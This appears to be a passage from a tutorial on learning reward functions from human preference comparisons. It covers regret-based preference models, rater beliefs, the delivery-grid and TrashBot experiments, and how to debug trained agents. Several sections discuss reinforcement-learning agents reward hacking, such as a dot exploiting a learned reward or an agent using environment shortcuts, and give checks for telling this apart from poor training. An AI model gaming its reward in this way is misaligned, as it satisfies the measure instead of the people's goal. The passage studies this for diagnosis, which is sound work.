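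The run-to-run failures are simpler to explain, since two agents trained on equally accurate reward models can still perform differently by chance. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low error on the comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy, even without bugs or bad luck.

It helps to monitor the agent as well. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) point out that faulty reinforcement-learning programs often run without an error message, and that the training loss may not reflect the agent's performance. Their tool tracks quantities such as the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its choices are and should start high and fall as the agent learns. On 11 faulty programs from a programmers' forum, the tool diagnosed the fault in 83 per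 cent of cases. Rahtz likewise found that entropy was a much more sensitive sign of progress than the reward per attempt.

### Whether the task can be learned at all

Rahtz warns against assuming that a task is easy because it looks easy. He advises training an ordinary agent on the task's own reward before adding a reward model. If that fails, training on comparisons derived from the same reward is unlikely to do better. He also advises anyone who builds a task to check whether its reward carries the information needed to solve it, and whether the reward depends only on what the agent has already observed or also on its current action.

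Suppose the dot task gives a reward of 1 at the exact centre and 0 everywhere else. If a random clip includes the centre 2 per cent of the time, only about 20 of the 500 initial comparisons will pair a clip that reaches the centre with one that doesn't. Nearly all the rest will be ties between two clips with no reward, and a tie only trains the reward model to score both clips equally. If the reward were minus the distance to the centre, almost every comparison would have a useful answer.

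The warning about actions matters because the reward model takes only frames as input. If the true reward function rewards the agent for pressing "left" when the dot is to the right of the centre, two identical frames can have different true rewards, depending on which button the agent presses next. The model has to give both frames the same value.

In Enduro, Rahtz noticed that a person compares clips covering nearly every position the car can have on the track, so he questioned how much of the success in such simple tasks came from the network generalising and how much from memorising examples. The same question applies to the dot. If the square had 100 possible positions and each clip lasted ten frames, 500 comparisons would contain 10,000 frames, or an average of 100 for each position. A table of values might then do as well as a neural network. Rahtz suggested trying a method almost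 that simple, which would rank the clips and reward the agent according to the rank of the most similar one. Another test would be to leave one quarter of the square out of the comparisons and see whether the learned reward still rises towards the centre there.

### A balancing cart that drifted left

AE Studio, a software consultancy, wrote *ae rlhf*, a version of the method that one person can run from start to finish, and tested it with human labels. Christiano and colleagues' processes ran concurrently, which suits a paid team. But a single person takes breaks, and a program that kept training during them could fit the old comparisons too closely. AE Studio's version therefore trains the agent for a fixed time, then waits until the person has compared the new clips before training again.

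The first test was CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole standing on it from falling. After one round of training, the agent kept the pole up, but the cart drifted left, and the developers wanted it to stay in the centre. After a second round, it barely drifted. Labelling and training together took less than 30 minutes.

AE Studio doesn't explain the drift, but the task's design suggests a reason. According to the software's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the cart starts within 0.05 units of the centre, and an attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. An untrained agent soon lets the pole fall, so the cart has little time to travel. The early clips would have differed mainly in how long the pole stayed up, so the person's answers would have given almost no information about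 where the cart should be. Any preference for the left could have come from the network's random initial weights, or from a few clips in which the pole happened to stay up longer while the cart moved left. Once the agent could balance the pole, the clips were long enough for the person to see the drift and choose against it.

This is an interpretation. The agent also trained for longer in the second round, and the extra training alone may have steadied the cart. One could test this by training a new agent for the same total time on the reward model from the first round. A quicker test is to give that model states in which the pole is upright and only the cart's position varies. If the reward is flat or higher on the left, the first-round comparisons had not taught the model where the cart should be.

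The official reward is 1 for every step until the attempt ends, wherever the cart is. An attempt lasts at most 500 steps, so a cart that drifts by less than about 0.005 units per step still gets the full reward. A program that compared clips using this reward would have called two balanced clips of equal length a tie, even if one cart was at the centre and the other near the edge.

### Telling a bug from a wrong reward

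When a dot sits in a corner, a training bug may be stopping the agent from optimising its reward properly. The reward may also be underspecified, meaning that it fits all of the human's answers so far, but those answers don't determine how to score the corner. Or the agent may be reward hacking, because the learned reward is higher in the corner. An underspecified reward often leads to reward hacking, as it did when the dot on a line ran past its target.

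We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the reward is at fault or the agent failed to explore. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates this on a 5 × 5 grid with a hand-written reward. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each other step, and rewards lose 5 per cent of their value with each step of delay. Falling into a pit ends the attempt. When Jueng raised the reward for the pit from −10 to 5, the agent learned to go to a pit in all ten runs. The goal was still worth more from the start, 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit, but the nearby pit kept ending the agent's attempts before it found the goal. Jueng at first mistook this failure to explore for reward hacking, which it resembles. With a pit reward of 20, the agent behaved in the same way, but going to the pit was now the best policy, worth 16.86, so the reward was at fault.

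Jueng computed the best policy for the written reward and compared the agent with it. Tien and colleagues' check serves the same purpose for a learned reward. It uses that reward to score the agent and a better-behaved one. In the square, the better-behaved dot can be scripted instead of trained, with a few lines of code that steer it straight to the centre and keep it there. If the scripted dot scores higher, the agent has failed to optimise its reward, because of a bug, poor exploration or too little training. Training on the true reward with the same code helps to narrow down the cause. If the agent in the corner scores higher, it is hacking the learned reward.

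The training log is a poor substitute for this check, because the rescaling step keeps pulling the average reward towards zero whether or not the agent improves. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) flags a possible problem when the average reward is above 0.5 and the agent completes the task less than 20 per cent of the time. The paper presents this as a rule of thumb, not proof of reward hacking. The rule also relies on a reward with a fixed scale, which rewards learned from comparisons don't have.

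If the learned reward is wrong, the next step is to ask for comparisons between clips of the dot in the corner and clips of it in the centre. If the reward model can fit the new answers and the retrained agent moves to the centre, the earlier comparisons probably hadn't shown which position the human preferred. If the model can't fit them, it may have a bug, or its input may lack something it needs. Rahtz's missing normalisation shows that a bug in the reward model can look like a shortage of comparisons.

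The task's code can be wrong too. If a dot that leaves the square on one side reappears at the centre, an agent may use that shortcut even when the reward is good. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also counts such exploits as reward hacking, but notes that the solution is usually to fix the environment, not the reward.

The question often stays open, as it did with AE Studio's agents for two Atari games. In Donkey Kong, the agent headed for the first ladder and got stuck before it. In Pong, it defended the bottom half of the screen and always lost the point when the ball came in at the top. The developers believed that more training would have solved both problems, but they didn't try it. They could have recorded a person playing Pong across the whole screen and scored the recording with the learned reward. If the recording had scored lower than the agent's play, more training on that reward would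 have been unlikely to help.

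## A delivery grid: what people judge when they compare partial paths

The human raters of Enduro rewarded progress towards overtaking as well as overtaking itself. The standard formula cannot represent this preference, because it assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), using people who had learned the true reward beforehand. They found that people also consider where a path leads, and proposed a formula that accounts for this.

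### Summed reward and regret

The summed reward of a segment is its return. Knox and colleagues' alternative is the segment's regret, which measures how much worse the segment is than optimal behaviour from the same starting state. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that any policy can still collect between state $s$ and the end of the attempt. If segment $A$ starts in state $s_0$, ends in state $s_T$ and has return $R(A)$, then

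$$\text{regret}(A) \;=\; V^*(s_0) - \big[\,R(A) + V^*(s_T)\,\big]$$

The bracket contains what the segment earned plus the best that can follow it. If every move in the segment is a best move, the regret is zero, and otherwise it is positive. The rest of the Bradley–Terry model stays the same, with minus the regret in place of the return:

$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

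Suppose a dot on a line gets a reward of −1 for every step, and the attempt ends when it reaches a goal five steps away. The best path goes straight to the goal, so $V^*$ at the start is −5. In segment $A$ the dot takes three steps towards the goal and ends two steps from it. In segment $B$ it takes three steps away and ends eight steps from it. Both segments have a return of −3, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret of $A$ is −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0, and the regret of $B$ is −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6. A model based on regret predicts that people will choose $A$ 99.8 per cent of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do.

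The two formulas can also favour opposite segments. Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Summed reward favours the first clip because the scrape is the only damage shown in either one.

If moves have random outcomes, the full definition of regret uses the average result of each action instead of what happened. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, so it has positive regret even when the ticket wins. Summed reward would still rank buying the winning ticket above not buying one.

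If two segments start in the same state and run to the end of the attempt, and chance plays no part, both formulas make the same prediction because nothing follows either segment. Some experimenters compare whole trajectories for this reason.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

In Knox and colleagues' task, a van moves one square at a time on a 10 × 10 map. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the attempt. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts another 1. Coins stay in place after the van passes, but a coin can at most cancel the penalty for the move, so the van can't gain reward by circling. The best plan from every square is to drive to the destination.

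The best move on this map is hard to work out, though bad moves are easy to spot. The researchers wanted this difficulty so that they could test the regret formula, which assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, on people who sometimes wouldn't.

The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The recruits learned the rules by driving the van around practice maps, with rewards expressed as dollars gained or lost. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths, most of them three steps long. The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who did badly on a quiz about the rules, and of 35 more who had at least once preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The results therefore describe attentive people applying a reward they had been taught, and people expressing their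 own goals may answer differently.

Because the true reward was known, Knox and colleagues put it into each formula, adjusting only the overall scale of the rewards, and measured how well the formula predicted people's answers. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The formulas typically gave the observed answer a probability of about 54 and 57 per cent, respectively. Regret did better, but neither formula predicted individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because people could call two paths equally good, and no prediction can bring the loss on a tie below 0.69.

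Another test compared only pairs with the same difference in summed reward. If people judged by summed reward alone, their answers would split the same way for every such pair. But their choices varied with how much each path had improved or worsened the van's prospects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is more direct evidence that people consider more than the rewards along the path.

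The researchers also fitted a formula with a separate weight for each part of regret, fixing the weight of the path's own rewards at 1. The best fit gave the prospects at the end of the path a weight of 0.94 and the prospects at the start a weight of −0.53. Regret would require 1 and −1, and summed reward would require 0 and 0. People thus seem to judge a path mostly by what it earned and where it left the van, and to adjust only partly for how good its starting position was. This mixed formula had a loss of 0.55. Adding the 2017 allowance for random answers, with its size fitted to the data, did not improve any of the three formulas.

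### A constant that comparisons can't reveal

Under the standard formula, a constant added to every reward cancels when the two segments have equal length. The constant is harmless in Reacher because every attempt has the same length, so adding it doesn't change how the policies rank.

When reaching the goal ends the attempt, adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behaviour is best. With a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 100 steps, the dot that starts five steps from the goal gets a return of −5 by walking to it and −100 by wandering until the limit. Adding 2 to every step makes each reward +1, so the returns become 5 and 100. An agent trained on the shifted reward will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Yet both rewards predict the same answer to every comparison of two three-step segments on the way to the goal, so more comparisons of this kind would not help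 tell them apart.

Under the regret formula, the constant does affect the predictions. With +1 per step, the best plan is to stay away from the goal until the limit. Neither segment $A$ nor segment $B$ rules out that plan, so both have zero regret and the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If people nearly always choose $A$, their answers are evidence against the shifted reward.

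One remedy within the standard formula is to include segments that end early and fix the reward after the end at zero. Suppose the dot reaches the goal on its first step in one segment and spends all three steps on the line in the other. With −1 per step, the returns are −1 and −3, so a person should prefer the early arrival. With +1 per step, they are +1 and +3, and the prediction reverses. One such comparison is therefore evidence about the constant. However, the remedy assumes that people treat the time after the end as worth nothing, which Knox and colleagues doubt is always true. A person might give a van credit for being able to start another delivery after finishing the first.

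The researchers found the problem in their own data. In the first 1,437 human comparisons, the two paths in each pair had the same number of moves before any ending. The researchers used each formula to fit a reward to these comparisons, computed the best policy for that reward, and scored the policy by the true reward on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal. The policy from the regret formula scored 0.999, and the policy from the standard formula scored −12.7. A van would score that low if it drove around indefinitely while its fuel costs added up.

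Knox and colleagues then collected more comparisons to help the standard formula, including pairs in which one path ended early. With the full data set, both formulas produced near-optimal driving. When they removed only the early-ending pairs, the standard formula fell back to −12.7, so the lack of such pairs was enough to explain its failure.

Regret's advantage was much smaller when the early-ending pairs were included. Knox and colleagues split the human answers into small sets and fitted a reward to each. With sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often, although the difference in scores for the smallest sets could be due to chance. They also tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true reward and found no significant difference between the formulas.

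Tests with synthetic labels gave similar results. In these tests, a program labelled the comparisons using the same model the researchers were fitting, either summed reward or regret. After 30 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal behaviour on 83 of 100 random maps and summed reward on 73. After 3,000 comparisons, regret did so on 96 maps and summed reward on 91. The gap was also small or absent for segments of 20 steps, perhaps because a longer segment shows more of the attempt.

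Regret takes more computation. The value $V^*$ depends on the reward, so each change to the reward model during fitting also changes the best policy, and in principle the program must solve the whole task again. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a collection of policies in advance. For each policy, they calculated how many road squares, bricks, coins and so on the van would encounter from any position. Multiplying these counts by the current reward weights gives the value of each policy, and the highest value in the collection is used in place of $V^*$. This works well for a reward with six adjustable weights, but a neural network that takes video as input has no such list of things to count.

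### Which rewards the answers determine

Knox and colleagues also asked which rewards could be recovered from unlimited data. They proved that if people judge by regret and compare every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely often, any reward function that reproduces the answers must have the same optimal policies as the true reward. Only segments made entirely of best moves have zero regret, so these segments rank highest. A reward function that reproduces the answers must rank the same segments highest, so the best moves in every state are the same under both reward functions.

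The theorem guarantees the right behaviour only in the task where people compared paths. Two rewards can have the same optimal policies on one map and different ones on another, so a learned reward may not work if the destination moves.

For summed reward, they prove that no such guarantee is possible in general. It fails in tasks whose attempts can differ in length, because of the constant. It can also fail when people make no random errors. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a win of 11 or a loss of 10, with equal chances. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the win is only 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. But a person who compares summed rewards without error ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss in both cases, so their answers can't show which action is better.

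Under the Bradley–Terry model, random errors would in principle supply this information. A person would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. Nobody will collect enough answers to measure that difference, and it would be risky to assume that people's mistakes follow the model so exactly.

In the remaining case, each segment is a single step. Comparing such segments can't reveal an unknown discount factor under the standard formula, because discounting only affects later steps. Different discount factors can make different policies optimal, so the best policy may remain undetermined. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of the method in language models treat a whole reply as a single step.

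### When regret-based answers are read as summed reward

Most software uses the standard formula, which assumes that people add up rewards, so it matters what happens if they judge by regret instead. In the line example, each step towards the goal has a regret of 0, standing still 1, and each step away 2. The standard formula can reproduce the answers perfectly by giving these actions rewards of 0, −1 and −2. The program has then learned the optimal advantage, which is each action's regret with the sign reversed, but treats it as the reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof of this result by Knox and several co-authors.

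An agent trained on these numbers may do very well, since each step's immediate reward already reflects whether the step is good. This can fail if the fit adds a constant to every step's reward, which comparisons between equal-length paths can't rule out. If the constant is 1.5, each step towards the goal earns 1.5 and each step spent standing still earns 0.5. Standing still for 100 steps then earns 50, while taking five steps to the goal earns only 7.5.

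The learned numbers also depend on where the goal is. If the goal moves to the other end of the line, the numbers are still higher for steps towards its old position. The true reward of −1 per step until arrival would not need to change.

In Knox and colleagues' synthetic tests, each formula performed best on answers that a program had generated with that same formula. Applying the summed-reward formula to regret-based answers hurt performance less than applying the regret formula to answers based on summed reward. The standard summed-reward formula may therefore perform well on human answers even if it describes them badly, provided the comparisons determine the constant and the task stays the same.

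### Beliefs about what happens next

The regret formula also makes the demanding assumption that people know how the task works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot which leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers a path that heads for the left edge. A learning program that models the edge as solid, and is built on the assumption that the person knows this, will wrongly infer that there is something valuable on the left.

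Marklund and Van Roy's alternative gives each segment a score of

$$R(A) + V(s_T)$$

They call this the bootstrapped return. It resembles the bracket in the regret formula, but $V$ is now the person's estimate of the reward that will follow, which may be wrong. The program learns $V$ and the reward from the comparisons as separate functions. It can then discard $V$ and train the agent on the reward alone.

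They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, and had a reward of 1 for that square and 0 for every other. One knew that the robot couldn't pass through the outer walls. The other believed that it could, and that it would come out on the opposite side of the grid, which made every corner look close to the goal. Each simulated person compared random three-step paths by the bootstrapped return, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model.

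The two gave different answers, but the program recovered the same reward from both sets. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, where the learned rewards range from 0 to 1. That is more than eight times the number Knox and colleagues kept from all 50 raters, for a grid a quarter of the size. Learning was slower when Marklund and Van Roy made the estimates of the future larger relative to the rewards. It was faster when both paths ended on the same square, because the estimates then cancel.

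The theoretical results compare what each formula recovers from unlimited answers of each kind. If people compare summed rewards, the bootstrapped formula still recovers a suitable reward, because $V$ can be zero everywhere. If people judge by regret, all three formulas can succeed when people's beliefs about the task are correct, but can fail otherwise. If people use the bootstrapped return, only the bootstrapped formula is reliable.

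These results apply to tasks that never end, where adding a constant to the reward does no harm. Marklund and Van Roy also shifted and rescaled the learned rewards before measuring the error in the grid experiment. On a map where arrival ends the attempt, a constant could matter, but it would still cancel in comparisons between segments of equal length. Learning it with this formula would also require segments that end early.

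They tested no human raters, but Knox and colleagues' data have some bearing on the question. The fitted weight on the prospects at the start of a path was 0.53, about halfway between the bootstrapped return, which gives them no weight, and regret, which gives them full weight. That fit used the correct value of each position, though, and the raters' own estimates may have differed.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

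A person may understand the task perfectly and still misjudge the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater prefers it because they assume the car drives perfectly, training will teach an imperfect car to drive next to the cliff.

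In the grid that Dandekar and colleagues built for this problem, reaching the goal is worth 200, falling off a cliff is worth −200, and each ordinary step is worth −1. Falling instead of reaching the goal therefore lowers the total reward by about 400, so a route that saves four steps is worth taking only if it raises the chance of a fall by less than about 1 percentage point.

Some researchers replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow. In their view, the ideal rater judges each path by what the agent will be able to do after training. To test this, they made the agent choose a random move some fraction of the time and had a program answer the comparisons under various assumptions about that fraction.

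The results support the idea only in part. When the agent made no random moves, the correct assumption gave an average return of 7.9, while the wrong ones gave between 1.7 and 3.5. When it chose at random half the time, the correct assumption was again the best, but only slightly, with a return of −7.4 against −8.5 for a simulated rater that assumed a perfect agent. When it chose at random a tenth of the time, assuming a perfect agent did better, with a return of 3.1 against 1.5 for the correct assumption.

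Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study with people. Some watched a simulated car drive safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

The people who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015; effect size, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

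This shows that a short video can change people's answers, but the reason is less certain. Seeing a crash may lower a person's opinion of the car, or it may make safety seem more important, which would be a change in what the person wants. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and the videos may have influenced which answers qualified. The researchers didn't train a car on the answers, so the study can't show whether more accurate beliefs would have led to better driving.

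They recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds. On this view, a developer has to both manage what raters believe and choose a formula.

### Making the answers fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people answer the way a chosen formula assumes, rather than looking for a formula that fits people's answers. They used the delivery grid and again taught everyone the true reward.

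In one experiment, one group saw each path's summed reward on screen and another saw its regret. In the next, raters learned to calculate one of these quantities, practised on example pairs with feedback, and then answered a question about it, such as which path had the highest score so far. A follow-up trained raters the same way on the delivery grid but had them compare paths in a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The lightest intervention changed only the question's wording. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The summed-reward version asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the regret version asked which path reflected better decision-making.

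The table gives the share of answers that each formula predicted correctly when it simply picked the path with the better score.

| Change | Target formula | Control group | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity on screen | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train the raters | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train on one game, compare in another | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
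| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training on summed reward had a large effect that carried over to the new game, while training on regret had a smaller effect that didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the raters were tired, since those trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Regret also had less room for improvement, because people in the control groups already answered more in line with regret than with summed reward. Rewording the question helped only for summed reward.

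The researchers also tried rewording the question on a map with tunnels that send the van to a random exit. Asking about decision-making lowered the fit with regret from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent. Asking which path people would prefer to start with, a wording meant to capture a version of regret that counts luck, raised the fit from 67.8 to 69.4 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

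The figures for the on-screen display may be too favourable. In over 40 per cent of the pairs shown to those two groups, one path ended early, compared with about 20 per cent in the control group, and such pairs may be easier to predict. The training and wording experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 or so pairs. But each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated every answer as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Dandekar and colleagues avoided this second problem by averaging each person's answers before testing.

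One objection is that these interventions change the answers that the formulas are fitted to. If a rater follows a rule exactly, the formula based on that rule will predict the answers perfectly, even if the rule leaves out something the rater cares about. The training for summed reward told raters to ignore whether a path might lead to a higher score later. When asked afterwards how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, these raters averaged 4.2, while the raters trained on regret averaged 6.3. Some of the improved fit for summed reward therefore seems to come from people setting aside their own judgement.

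Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change how people turn their goals into answers, not the goals themselves. This is plausible in their experiments, because everyone had learned the same reward and passed a test on it. They also considered whether the training had merely taught people the reward better. If so, the answers should have fitted both formulas better, but each kind of training produced the best fit only for its own formula. In a task where nobody can write down the reward, it would be much harder to tell whether training had changed people's goals or only how they expressed them.

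Every set of instructions influences the raters' answers, so leaving raters alone doesn't avoid the problem. The 2017 instructions for Reacher, for example, told people how to weigh a steady clip against an uneven one. It's probably better to choose the influence deliberately and measure it. The measure should be how the trained agent behaves, not how well a formula predicts the answers.

Raters trained to compare summed rewards gave answers that fitted the standard formula far better than the control group's, yet the rewards learned from those answers often led to poor driving. Most of the pairs came from random moves, and too few showed a van reaching its destination early. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 synthetic comparisons in which one path did so, the learned rewards produced near-optimal driving more often.

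## A trash-collecting robot taught by three comparisons

In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) fitted a reward with three weights to only three comparisons, whereas Knox and colleagues fitted one with six weights to 1,812 human comparisons. In the 2021 paper's TrashBot task, a robot moves on a plane and should pick up trash while keeping out of a gray region around the edge. It picks up a piece by moving close to it, and a new piece then appears in the white region. Each test attempt lasts 100 steps.

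The learned reward is a weighted sum of three features, each 1 or 0 at every step: whether the robot is in the gray region, whether it is in the white region, and whether it is picking up trash.

One author drove the robot by remote control to produce three pairs of paths, and the authors ranked each pair themselves. The first pair was meant to teach that picking up trash is good, and the second that entering the gray region is bad. In the third, the preferred path spent less time in the gray region and picked up more trash.

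### Why three comparisons leave many rewards possible

Javed and colleagues point out that being in the white region correlated with a path being preferred but wasn't the reason for the preference. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose every path lasts 50 steps and every position is either white or gray. In the first pair, both paths stay in the white region, and only the better one picks up trash (three pieces). In the second, neither path picks up trash, and the worse one spends 20 steps in the gray region. In the third, the better path has 5 gray steps and three pieces of trash, while the other has 20 gray steps and one piece.

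The table shows the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to all three rankings together, under five possible rewards.

| Reward | White | Gray | Trash | Probability of the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid gray, collect trash | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Stay in white, collect trash | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Small cost in white, larger cost in gray, collect trash | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 81% |
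| Stay in white, trash worth little | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 57% |
| Stay in white, avoid trash | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 43% |

Three comparisons can't rule out the reward that penalises picking up trash, which explains the rankings about half as well as the best rewards do. Its large weight on white makes the second and third rankings almost certain, and its small penalty on trash gives the first a probability just under one half.

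Some of the ambiguity is harmless. "Avoid gray, collect trash" and "stay in white, collect trash" differ by a constant 0.5 per step, which doesn't matter here because every attempt has the same length. More generally, ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining rewards lead to the same outcome, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They prove that unlimited comparisons between all possible segments, including those of different lengths, would determine the reward of every possible step if people's errors followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They leave open how much a small data set can determine. More comparisons would help TrashBot, but a learned reward can still fail after tens of thousands of them.

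### Robots that stayed in the white region

Javed and colleagues compared six methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. GAIL trains the robot until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, and RAIL is a variant that also tries to avoid unusually bad attempts. These three methods received only the better path from each pair. The standard preference method fits the single reward that best explains the rankings, as in the 2017 experiments but with no new comparisons during training. Bayesian REX finds many rewards that fit the rankings and trains on their average. Their own method, PG-BROIL, uses the same rewards but gives extra weight to those under which the robot does badly.

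| Method | Pieces of trash per attempt | Steps in the gray region |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Standard preference method | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

These are averages over ten training runs with 100 test attempts each. The standard method learned a large weight on trash and a small positive weight on white. Its robot mostly stayed in the white region, collecting the small reward, and picked up few pieces of trash. The average reward from Bayesian REX had roughly equal weights on white and trash. With such weights, a robot that stays in the white region for 100 steps earns 100 units, and picking up eight pieces of trash adds only eight more.

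The problem here seems to be poor training rather than reward hacking, which it resembles. Weights of 0.1 for white, −0.2 for gray and 0.7 for trash fit the description of the standard method's reward. With these weights and the averages in the table, the standard robot earns about 11.5 per attempt and the PG-BROIL robot about 15.9. The PG-BROIL robot earns more under any reward that values trash and prefers white to gray. So by Tien and colleagues' check, the standard robot failed to maximise its own learned reward. Javed and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a local maximum, meaning behaviour that no small change improves. The learned reward seems to have been hard to train on, even though it ranked these two robots correctly.

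### Sampling rewards that fit the rankings

PG-BROIL begins with a collection of possible rewards, which it gets from the method that Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, call Bayesian REX. Bayes' rule makes the probability of a set of weights $w$, given the rankings, proportional to

$$P(\text{rankings} \mid w)\;P(w)$$

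The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability, as in the last column of the table of possible rewards. The second is how plausible the weights were before the comparisons. If all weights were equally plausible at that point, "avoid gray, collect trash" would be about twice as probable as "stay in white, avoid trash".

The program draws samples by a random walk through the possible weights. At each step, it proposes a small random change and calculates how well the new weights fit the rankings. It accepts any change that improves the fit. It accepts a change that worsens the fit with a probability equal to the ratio of the new fit to the old, and otherwise keeps the current weights. Over a long walk, the program visits each set of weights in proportion to its probability. Javed and colleagues ran 20,000 steps, discarded the first 500 and kept 20 samples from the rest.

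The walk is fast because the program doesn't train a robot on each set of weights it tries. It counts the features along each demonstrated path once and reuses the counts for every new set of weights, much as Knox and colleagues did on the delivery grid. In Brown and colleagues' Atari experiments, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. An older method, which had to solve the task for every proposed reward, would have needed more than ten hours for a single sample.

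### Balancing the average against the worst cases

The robot now has to act without knowing which of the sampled rewards is right. Training on their average ignores how badly it might do under some of them. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed maximising a mixture of two quantities:

$$\lambda \times \text{average return} \;+\; (1-\lambda) \times \text{CVaR}_\alpha$$

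The average is over the sampled rewards. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over only the worst $1-\alpha$ share of them, which is the worst 5 per cent if $\alpha$ is 0.95. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where only CVaR counts, to 1, where only the average does.

Suppose there are three equally likely rewards. Policy A earns 10, 8 and −6 under them, and policy B earns 3 under each. A has the higher average, 4 against 3. The worst third is a single reward, so CVaR is −6 for A and 3 for B. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1 for A and 3 for B. B scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.9.

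Brown, Niekum and Petrik solved for the best policy directly, which requires a task with a limited number of states and known rules. Javed and colleagues adapted the objective to continuous movement. The robot makes some attempts under its current policy, and the program calculates their return under every sampled reward function. It then adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the reward functions with the lowest returns. This takes more calculation than ordinary training but no additional attempts.

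The TrashBot experiment used $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. With 20 samples, the worst 5 per cent is essentially one reward. That reward gets a weight of 0.24 in each update, and the other 19 get 0.04 each. Which reward is worst can change as the robot learns.

According to Javed and colleagues, the method worked because many of the samples had a negative weight on white, so a robot that stayed there did badly under them. This explanation seems incomplete, because a penalty on white can't by itself make the robot look for trash if it must always be in either white or gray. In the one run they analysed, samples with a lower weight on white also tended to have a higher weight on trash (correlation −0.46). The method's extra weight on bad cases probably went to samples with a high reward for trash, which would have given the robot a stronger reason to collect it.

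Which reward counts as worst is also somewhat arbitrary. A robot that spends all 100 steps in white and picks up two pieces earns 1 under "avoid gray, collect trash" and 51 under "stay in white, collect trash", even though both rewards have the same best behaviour. One can remove this difference by subtracting what a demonstration of the same length earns under each reward. Javed and colleagues derive a version of their method that does this, but present the main algorithm with plain returns.

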